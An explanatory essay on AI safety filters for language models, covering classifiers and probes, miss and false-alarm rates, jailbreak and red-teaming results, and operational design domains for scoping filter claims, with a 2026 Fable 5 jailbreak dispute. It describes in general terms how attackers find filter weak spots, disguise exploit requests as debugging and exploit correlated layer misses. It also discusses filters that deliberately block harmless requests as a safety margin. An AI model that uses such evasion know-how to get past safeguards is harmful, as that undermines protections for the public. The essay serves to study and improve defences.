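# Stating the conditions under which an AI safety filter's claims hold

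## Safety filters and the claims made for them

A safety filter is any mechanism that stops an AI system from giving harmful help. Companies that sell access to large language models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use these filters because a model that can debug a hospital's software can often also help someone break into it. The filters these companies describe in most detail cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

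Developers also publish claims about how well their filters work, such as that a filter blocks a certain share of harmful requests or that testers attacked it for a thousand hours without getting through. These claims are true only under certain conditions, which public statements often omit. Some of the conditions follow from how the filter works.

### How the filters work

The first and simplest filter is refusal, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests, partly by having it practise on prompts written to trick it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes two versions of this training in a single model. What Astra refuses depends on which version OpenAI applies to the user's account. Under the standard boundary, Astra helps with much "dual-use" security work, which is useful to both attackers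 and defenders. OpenAI can switch on a stricter boundary for accounts it considers risky, and Astra then declines most of that work.

Few developers rely on refusal alone. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current training techniques too weak for that and describe the monitoring that Google DeepMind adds. The usual addition is a guard classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or blocked. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer while the main model is still writing it. To train the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote a list of rules (the "constitution") about permitted and forbidden content. The rules allow a recipe for mustard but forbid one for mustard gas. Anthropic then had its model Claude generate large numbers of examples of both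 kinds of content, and trained the classifiers on those.

A safety filter that checks requests and answers separately can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the request. An exchange classifier catches some of these by judging the answer together with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. Testers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the filter used 50% more compute.

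A probe is much cheaper. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, at every word or word fragment. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the simplest (linear) version it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results up and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ the squeezing function. The main model already computes x when it answers, so the probe adds very little computation. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures for one open model, a probe needs roughly a twenty-thousandth of the computation of even a small separate classifier. One odd word can make the score spike spuriously, so Cunningham and colleagues average the score over neighbouring words before deciding.

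In practice, developers combine these parts in layers. A filter that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the final score combined the two. SC Media reported the same two-stage design for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. OpenAI runs a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity, followed by a slower reasoning model that determines whether the answer breaks the rules. Developers combine the parts because they have different weaknesses, so a figure for one layer does not describe the whole system. OpenAI's jailbreak scores for Astra, for example, come from the model without its classifiers.

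### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A guard classifier or probe produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks. Whatever the threshold, the filter will make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it blocks.

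The counts below are invented. They show the results of one filter run three times on the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, with only the threshold changed between runs.

| Threshold | Harmful: blocked / missed | Miss rate | Harmless: blocked / allowed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 990 / 10 | 1% | 120 / 880 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 950 / 50 | 5% | 30 / 970 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 800 / 200 | 20% | 4 / 996 | 0.4% |

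The developer of this filter could truthfully advertise that it blocks 99%, 95% or 80% of harmful requests. A filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so a miss rate is hard to interpret until one knows the false alarm rate at the same setting. (How many of the blocked requests are really harmful is a further matter, which depends on how rare harmful requests are in the traffic.)

Developers choose the threshold in different ways. Kramár and colleagues pick the value that minimises a weighted sum of the two errors on a validation set (examples kept out of training), giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. Cunningham and colleagues mostly set the false alarm rate first. In several comparisons, they set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then count what attackers get past it. This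 makes the comparison fair, because no filter can look strong merely by blocking more.

Anthropic deliberately accepted many more false alarms for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so as to miss fewer harmful ones. The company made the margin larger than in any earlier launch, and in biology it began by blocking nearly every query. Two months later it rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests that the system diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can reduce false alarms without increasing misses, if the new classifier better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the announcement gives no miss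 rate from before or after the change, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 85% reduction was achieved without missing more harmful requests.

OpenAI reports an outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio found that the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. The miss rate therefore fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. The test compared two different models, not two settings of the same filter, but a reader who saw only the miss rates would not know that false alarms had increased.

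### Jailbreaks and red-teaming

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safety filter should have blocked. Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to find jailbreaks. Red-teamers may be staff, hired specialists, members of the public competing for a cash reward (a "bug bounty") or, increasingly, other AI models.

Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. Anthropic separates minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. An attacker who has one does not need to find a new technique for each step of a project.

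Defining a universal jailbreak as one that works on "most or all" queries combines two different tests. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that works on a majority of the target queries in a domain, but their headline result uses a stricter test. No attack on the final system answered all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found one attack on that system that answered more than five of the eight, which would seem to make it universal under the majority definition but not under the stricter test. The paper reports both findings, but summarizing them only as "no universal jailbreak" leaves out this attack.

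People disagree about what counts as a "jailbreak". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. A separate finding had larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After the US government learned of this, it put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic classes the finding as minor, arguing that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. That seems a reasonable argument about severity, but the filter still let through something it was set to block, and a claim about "jailbreaks" has to make clear whether such a case counts.

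### Four kinds of claim

People often run together four kinds of statement about a filter, each of which needs different evidence.

A statement of intention describes what the developer wants the filter to do. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed one for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. They are "intended to block" ransomware, malware development and sabotage of physical systems, among other things. They are not intended to block debugging or log analysis, and fraud, scams and game cheating are outside their scope. A single miss does not refute such a statement, but testers can use it to determine what counts as a miss. Developers sometimes word intentions as if they were results. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 mentions safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks", and that sentence includes no rate.

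A filter's measured rate describes its performance on a particular test set. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains that attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly, and their scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. Perfect scores also depend on how the filter was tested. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Fable 5's classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, but the evaluation made no attempt to evade them. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no harmful compliance, but it used single-message requests.

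Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards before release, and OpenAI states that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model capable enough to do the task well. This is evidence of what those testers could do with the access and time they had. Testers with different skills or resources may get a different result. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for one of the paper's intermediate systems, but that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme then found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

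A stronger claim than any of these would be a guarantee with a stated probability, such as "with 95% confidence, fewer than one in a thousand requests of this kind will get through." Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built on deep learning. Strictly, those remarks rule out only a promise of zero failures. A promise of few failures is hard to make mainly because it requires some account of which requests will arrive, and attackers choose theirs after studying the filter. The 95% confidence intervals that OpenAI prints beside its jailbreak scores cover the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts, but not attacks unlike those prompts, so they don't provide this kind of guarantee.

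### What "blocks 95% of attacks" leaves unsaid

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the company's first classifiers "blocked 95% of attacks that might otherwise bypass Claude's built-in safety training". The figure comes from a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one.

In round counts, the classifiers reduced successes from 8,600 to 440 out of 10,000 attempts, a drop of 94.9%. Anthropic's original announcement, in February 2025, instead gives the share of all attempts refused, which is over 95% (9,560 of 10,000). The two percentages nearly agree only because the unprotected model let through so many of these prompts. If it had let through only 10%, the same final rate of 4.4% would have meant that the classifiers stopped 56% of the attacks that would otherwise have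 succeeded, while the share of all attempts refused would still have been 95.6%.

That is only the question of what to divide by. The short sentence omits a good deal more:

- Which harms it covers. A classifier that Anthropic trained on rules about chemical weapons may do nothing about fraud.
- Whose attacks they were. A developer's own generated prompts, a public list of known tricks and a paid specialist are three different opponents.
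- The language and form of the requests. Anthropic translated some of its training examples, but one overall percentage cannot show whether protection is equal across languages. Length matters as well: Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail to carry over to long ones.
- The interface and the account. On OpenAI's figures, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits under its standard safeguards, and 92% for users in a programme for vetted defenders.
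- The number of tries. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with twenty attempts would get through at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a persistent attacker also learns from the failures.
- The date and version. A false alarm rate measured on Fable 5's biology classifier in July 2026 describes a filter that Anthropic replaced in August.

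A safety filter's operating envelope is the full set of stated conditions under which a claim about the filter is meant to hold. When a developer writes the envelope down, testers can look for failures inside it and customers can check whether their own use falls within it. If a customer's use falls outside it, for instance because their users write in a language that nobody tested, the 95% figure gives them no information about how well the filter will protect them.

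## Operational design domains, from vehicles to AI systems

Makers of automated vehicles faced a similar problem earlier. A car that drives itself well on a dry motorway may not cope with a city street in snow, so its maker has to state the conditions under which it should work. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, a widely used standard for driving-automation terms, defines the ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, reproduces this definition and lists the usual kinds of restriction: environment, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

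### What an ODD contains

An ODD starts from a list of attributes and the values each can take. Shakeri's *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs Current Practices Standards and a Systematic Approach* uses two attributes, road type (motorway, regional or rural) and time of day (day or night). These give six combinations, and at any moment the car is in exactly one of them, such as a regional road by day. The maker then chooses which combinations the car has to handle. The invented example below is for a feature that drives only on motorways, and it adds a limit on rain.

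| Condition | Inside the ODD | Tests | If the condition stops holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway | Drive on motorways; approach an exit; try to switch the feature on in a village | Ask the driver to take over before the exit |
| Time of day | Day or night | Drive at noon, at dusk and at midnight | Cannot happen |
| Rainfall | Up to 10 mm an hour | Drive in 0, 10 and 20 mm an hour | Slow down and ask the driver to take over; if nobody does, stop somewhere safe |

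ISO 34503 (2023), a standard for specifying ODDs, sorts test scenarios by whether they fall inside the ODD, on its boundary or outside it. The outside tests check that nobody can misuse the system in situations its maker did not design it for. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, says the maker must demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely while the conditions hold, detects when they stop holding, and reaches a safe state when that happens. By these criteria, a developer who writes only "we did not test this filter in Swahili" has stated a limit but not what the filter does when it receives a request in Swahili.

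### What an ODD is not

An ODD differs from a product's intended use, the purpose its maker has in mind, such as taking people to work. One commute can include roads inside the ODD and roads outside it. Similarly, a developer's list of harms a classifier should block describes its intended use without specifying the languages in which the blocking works or the attackers it works against.

ISO distinguishes the conditions a vehicle is designed for, its operational design domain (ODD), from those it actually meets. The "target operational domain" covers conditions where the vehicle will operate, and the "current operational domain" covers conditions around it right now. Since the ODD depends on the vehicle's design and the target domain depends on the place, either can be larger. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs in the target domain, so it asks for an objective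 boundary to the ODD and a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle crosses it.

A test set is a sample from the ODD, and two testers can draw very different samples from the same ODD. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that tells cats from dogs in pictures. It classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly. Within the same ODD, a tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would correctly calculate an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs would correctly calculate 86%. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

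To remedy this, Wiesbrock attaches probabilities to the ODD itself. The modeller divides the domain into classes and states how often each one occurs. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, then black dogs have a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7, and about a seventh of the test pictures should show them. Ideally, the classes are narrow enough that the system fails equally often on everything within a class. Wiesbrock admits that modellers can hardly achieve this systematically, but argues that any approximation of the real proportions is better than none.

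### Khlaaf's extension to general AI systems

The idea moved beyond vehicles when Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed ODDs for AI systems in general, including models that can do many different jobs. Without a stated domain, Khlaaf argues, such a model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess its risks. Aviation regulators do not certify "vehicles" in the abstract. They approve one design against particular airworthiness requirements, and Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model in the same way. The proposal names five dimensions:

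- Application or domain, such as health, law or critical infrastructure.
- Users and agents, including end users, data labellers, the people whom the data describe and the humans who oversee the system.
- Vector, meaning the part of the system through which a harm can arise or spread, such as the training data, the model or the interface.
- Protected characteristics, such as age, race, disability and language.
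- Assets, such as money, data and computing power.

An assessor goes through the combinations and asks what could go wrong in each. One of Khlaaf's examples is using a skin cancer classifier on non-white skin. The domain is health, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible effect is that the classifier labels a cancer as benign.

Khlaaf designed these dimensions to find hazards in whole products, and they only partly fit a safety filter. The list includes language as a protected characteristic, which is a good reason to want equal protection across languages. For a filter, language is also a property of the input that may determine whether a jailbreak works. The entries under users and agents do not include an attacker, and no dimension covers how many attempts an attacker makes. Khlaaf presents the list as a baseline and invites additions, so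 a developer could add the attacker and the number of attempts.

### Domains for learned components

A product and a learned component inside it can have different ODDs. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which the aircraft has to function. In the example, a machine-learned component that helps with takeoff is specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too little data from below sea level, so they restrict the model itself to altitudes of zero and up. Heavy cargo aircraft then turn out to take off at up to Mach 0.5, so the model, the specification and actual operation have three different domains.

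Safety filters have the same layers. For instance, the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts had a smaller operational design domain than the product around them.

Kaakai and colleagues also describe "novelty" data, which are inputs that appear to lie inside the ODD but would fall outside it if its list of conditions were complete. In their example, the ODD lists altitude and speed but not air temperature. In warm air, the model receives ordinary values for altitude and speed and returns a response suited to different conditions. Monitoring during flight may not catch this, because if engineers had known which feature to monitor, they would already have included it in the ODD.

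One way to rely less on experts' lists is to derive the ODD from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded state as a point in a space whose axes are quantities such as altitude and speed. Each point i gets a function αᵢ(x) that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state x, the method combines all N functions into one score:

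α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A new state counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using held-back records, so that the method wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of states like the recorded ones.

They tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they knew. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But with the share of wrong exclusions set at 10%, it recognised only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded states did not cover large areas of the true ODD.

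Christensen and colleagues warn that such an ODD shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. An unsafe condition that occurs in the records stays inside the ODD. This would be a serious flaw in a safety filter's ODD, because an unnoticed jailbreak would appear in the logs as ordinary traffic. The researchers also did not test the method under distribution shift (a difference between test inputs and those in use).

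### Four premises, tried on a language filter

The argument for borrowing ODDs for safety filters needs four premises:

- A safety claim means something only relative to conditions.
- Developers can list the conditions.
- Someone can tell, while the system is in use, whether the conditions hold.
- The environment does not seek out the boundary.

ISO treats the ODD as unlimited only for vehicles at level 5, the highest level of driving automation, because they can operate everywhere. The equivalent AI safety filter would stop every jailbreak in every setting, and Anthropic doubts anyone can build one.

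Listing the conditions is harder for text than for roads. Rainfall can be measured, as can a few properties of a request, such as its length, and the account type and medium are easy to state. Subject matter is harder to define precisely, and there is no unit for how heavily someone has disguised a request. Even for cars, Hawkins notes, none of the published lists of conditions guarantees completeness. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that an assessor of a general-purpose language model has to consider every function it might perform and every environment it might work in. They think hazards are much easier to anticipate when a system has one job. For example, a medical advice service has no need to ask its language model about chemical weapons, so its developer can rule out the whole subject. The premise that the conditions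 can be listed therefore looks reasonable for a narrow product and doubtful for an open-ended chatbot.

It can also be hard to tell whether the conditions hold. Software can count words, look up an account and usually identify a language. Recognising an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak is harder, since a detector that could do it reliably would itself be a better filter. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that whatever recognises the ODD needs its own assurance. They think this recognition may be simple enough to do without AI in small, specialised driving domains, but that seems unlikely when the conditions depend on the meaning of a text.

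*OffTopicEval* (2025) tested an easier version of the task, in which language models set up for a specific purpose had to accept relevant queries and refuse others. Even the strongest models were unreliable, although extra instructions in the prompt improved refusals substantially. The test relied on the models' own judgement, and a separate topic classifier might do better. A filter can usually reach a safe state more easily than a car at speed, because the system can decline to answer or pass the request to a weaker model.

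The premise about the environment fails for AI safety filters because attackers deliberately search for inputs that a filter gets wrong, whereas rain falls regardless of whether a car's cameras can handle it. Attackers look for the boundary of the tested conditions and also for weak spots well inside it. An attacker could lower the accuracy of Wiesbrock's classifier from 90.7% to 85% by sending it only dogs, and lower it further by sending only the kinds of dog it gets wrong. Average accuracy over a domain is therefore weak evidence of protection against someone who can choose where in the domain to attack.

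Khlaaf's distinction between safety and security explains this failure. Safety engineering, where ODDs come from, protects the surroundings from the system, while security protects the system from hostile agents in its surroundings. Khlaaf answers that a safety assessment can include threats as one type of hazard. A developer can do this by adding an attacker budget to the conditions, stating the time, queries, money, skill and access that the claim assumes an attacker has. The developer can enforce some of that budget, for instance by limiting attempts per account, but cannot see how skilled or patient a user is.

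For honest users, the premise still mostly holds. A chemistry student does not look for questions that a classifier will wrongly block, so a false alarm rate measured on representative requests can predict the rate in later use, roughly as a car's test results predict its later performance.

### The objection that a model has a domain of its own

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, raise an objection that applies even without attackers. People describe a domain in terms of fog, rain and road markings, for example, but a learned component works on arrays of numbers and may divide up the world quite differently. In their paper, an image classifier labels street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and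 lost the information about the pedestrian's path. They think a tighter human description or more training data will at best close a few gaps, and may create false confidence.

Ryan and McDermid propose using the human description to design the component, then examining the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. Engineers would use the gaps between the description and that domain for safety analysis and monitoring. They would retrain only where a gap is dangerous and they have no better remedy, partly because retraining can shift the model's domain and force them to redo the analysis. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible any of this is.

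Language filters give the objection some support. For example, odd words made Cunningham and colleagues' probe scores spike, and few developers would think to list "contains no odd words" as a condition.

A defender of ODDs can reply that an ODD specifies where a claim applies and need not describe how the model represents the world. Customers need limits in words they can compare with their own use. If a filter fails on some strange class of English requests, a claim that it works on English requests is false, and testers can show this. This reply seems right, but it relies on testers finding the strange class, and a label as broad as "English" gives them little idea where to look. Red-teaming helps because it finds actual failures, including ones nobody expected, but it does not cover the whole domain.

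Bloomfield and Rushby instead suggest placing less trust in the learned component and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. They also suggest dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs", each with a suitable backup guard. The backup might be radar with emergency braking in traffic, or longer-range cameras with speed control on a highway. A filter developer could similarly build separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, but those would also be learned models, with the same mismatch between their domains and the human description.

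### Claims in assume-guarantee form

An assume-guarantee contract is a standard way for engineers to write a claim together with its conditions. It takes the form "if assumption A holds, then property G holds with probability at least p". A hypothetical contract for a filter might be "if a request is English text of under 2,000 words from an ordinary account, then the filter misses at most 2% of requests for help with chemical weapons". The 2% limit also depends on the mix of requests.

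The contract's guarantee applies only when its assumption holds. A developer can therefore make almost any bound true by narrowing the assumption until hardly any real traffic satisfies it, so readers need to know what share of real traffic meets the assumption.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply such contracts to AI agents, systems in which a language model plans and takes actions. They argue that no single guardrail can certify an agent, because the information needed to check it becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and the rules before the robot observes anything. The second checks whether the world is currently inside the ODD, which here means a certified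 set of world states. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls movement and force while the robot acts. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

If the three layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

or zero, if that sum is negative. Three layers at 99% each give at least 97%, and three at 95% give at least 85%. The bound does not require the layers to fail independently.

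If any layer of a filter can block a request, a harmful request gets through only when every layer misses it. Two layers that each miss 5% of harmful requests would together miss 0.25% if their misses were independent, but 5% if they missed the same requests. Bensalem and colleagues point out that layers built on the same language model can fail together, so a developer who multiplies miss rates may badly overstate the protection. Attackers will also look for requests that every layer misses.

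This position paper illustrates its bounds with example figures. It concentrates on safety more than on security, so it does not fix the failed premise about attackers. The paper acknowledges that standard statistical methods for independent samples do not directly apply, because each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps. It also acknowledges that when a developer updates or replaces the underlying model, the contract's form stays the same but someone has to estimate all the probabilities again.

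Another problem with the classical contract is that any violation of the assumption, however small, voids the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer a contract in which a small violation weakens the guarantee at most proportionately. This requires a way to measure how far an input lies from the assumed conditions. Engineers can do this for time or speed, but nobody yet has an adequate measure for meaning. For example, a prompt can keep its meaning when every word is changed, and adding a single "not" can reverse it.

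## Which harms a claim covers

A safety filter's harm scope is the set of harms that a claim about the filter covers. To state it, a developer has to sort requests into those the filter must block, those it may block, those it should allow and those it does not address.

Treating a request as one the filter "may" block, rather than must block, can greatly change the filter's measured performance. Suppose testers send a filter 500 plainly harmful requests and 500 borderline ones, and it blocks 490 of the harmful requests and 250 of the borderline ones. If blocking borderline requests is optional, the filter has missed 10 of 500, a miss rate of 2%. If it must block them too, the same results give 260 misses out of 1,000, or 26%.

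### Why protection differs between domains

The UK government's AI Security Institute has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested, but the time it needs depends heavily on the type of harm. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's experts took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to jailbreak it for other kinds of harm. Davies calls expert time a rough metric, but imprecise timing is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap.

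The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives two reasons why protection varies by subject. A developer may add a monitoring model that looks for only one category of harm, which leaves the other categories much easier to attack. Some subjects also have fewer harmless uses, so a developer can block more requests about them without hindering honest customers. For example, few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but ordinary programmers regularly deal with software vulnerabilities.

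Both reasons depend on where developers choose to spend effort. Davies found that this effort matters much more than the model's capability and produces large differences between developers. These choices explain why public evidence about jailbreaks looks so contradictory, since a developer can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while people are posting toxic output from the same model.

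A claim that names a category, such as "biological misuse", also needs to describe which requests count. The UK AI Security Institute found that coverage can be uneven within a category, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

### A narrow scope from 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states an unusually narrow scope. It describes the stricter precautions (ASL-3) that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. The harm covered is giving people with a basic technical education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At launch the classifiers covered only part of this harm, because Anthropic had trained them only on biological weapons.

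The precautions mainly target universal jailbreaks that leave the model capable enough to be useful. Anthropic does not aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts. Its example is the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin, which the filter often blocks anyway. Getting that formula from the model therefore does not refute the claim.

The reasoning behind this comes from biosecurity experts, who told Anthropic that making such weapons takes a long time and often fails, so a model would mostly contribute through repeated help over a long period. But they also said that these projects often have one or more bottleneck steps. A narrow jailbreak that answered questions about just one of those steps might help a good deal, and a scope built around universal jailbreaks gives narrow jailbreaks less attention.

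To train the classifiers, Anthropic sorted uses into three categories: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but relevant to weapons. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions, so the scope depended partly on who was asking.

By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of biology questions was enough. It said in its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 that this was because models had become better at real scientific tasks and because it now also worried about well-resourced attackers. Fable 5 therefore launched with a very broad block on biology. Comparing its filter's miss rate with that of the earlier, narrower filter would be misleading, since the newer filter had to catch far more.

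### The published scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories rather than blocking the whole subject, which would shut out the people who defend computer systems. It published the categories after Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, along with a list of subjects that the cyber classifiers do not address.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
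|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
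| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing captured malware | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |
| Out of scope | Scams without malware, game cheating, solving captchas | Leave to other safeguards, or allow |

Prohibited activities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk activities are a normal part of security work, and whether they are legitimate depends on who is doing them and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot reliably check identity or permission, so it blocks honest professionals too. Anthropic therefore vets people separately. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access with reduced blocking for approved security teams, while Anthropic's general models still block most cyber work.

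Similar requests can fall into different categories. Fixing a known vulnerability is benign, finding a vulnerability that other models could find is low-risk, and finding one that they could not is high-risk. Phishing that delivers malware is a prohibited use, but a scam email without malware is out of scope. Separate classifiers block some out-of-scope activities, so being out of scope does not mean that Anthropic allows something. The list does not specify which activities are blocked, so a customer worried about fraud would learn little from it.

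The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic argues that it also limits the damage from jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only probably harmless material. This seems right for a jailbreak that makes a request look a little safer than it is. The margin would help much less if an attacker made a request for an exploit look like routine debugging, because the classifier would then place it well inside the allowed area.

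### What happens to a blocked request

On most interfaces, flagged requests to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user is told. At launch, Anthropic reported that this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company considers an answer from Opus 4.8 a much better experience than a refusal.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's tests support a weaker claim. The company gave its models known crashes in Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked them to build working exploits. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%.

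Opus 4.8 also has cyber safeguards, but they are weaker than Fable 5's. In another test that Anthropic describes, an automated attacker tried to get models to carry out short offensive tasks, many of them simple. It completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

"Blocked" can therefore mean that a weaker model handles the request and may still help. The company concludes that Fable 5 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. This claim covers only additional harm, so it could be true even if Opus 4.8 gave attackers substantial help.

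### The dispute of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The system card published at launch disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak in a few hours that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. With about two more days, the institute sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably complete a long one.

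On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called Trump administration officials. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared a report on how its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality right away,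 so it cut off everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the evidence as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, developers would have to stop releasing new ones almost entirely.

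Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask, which the model was meant to help with.

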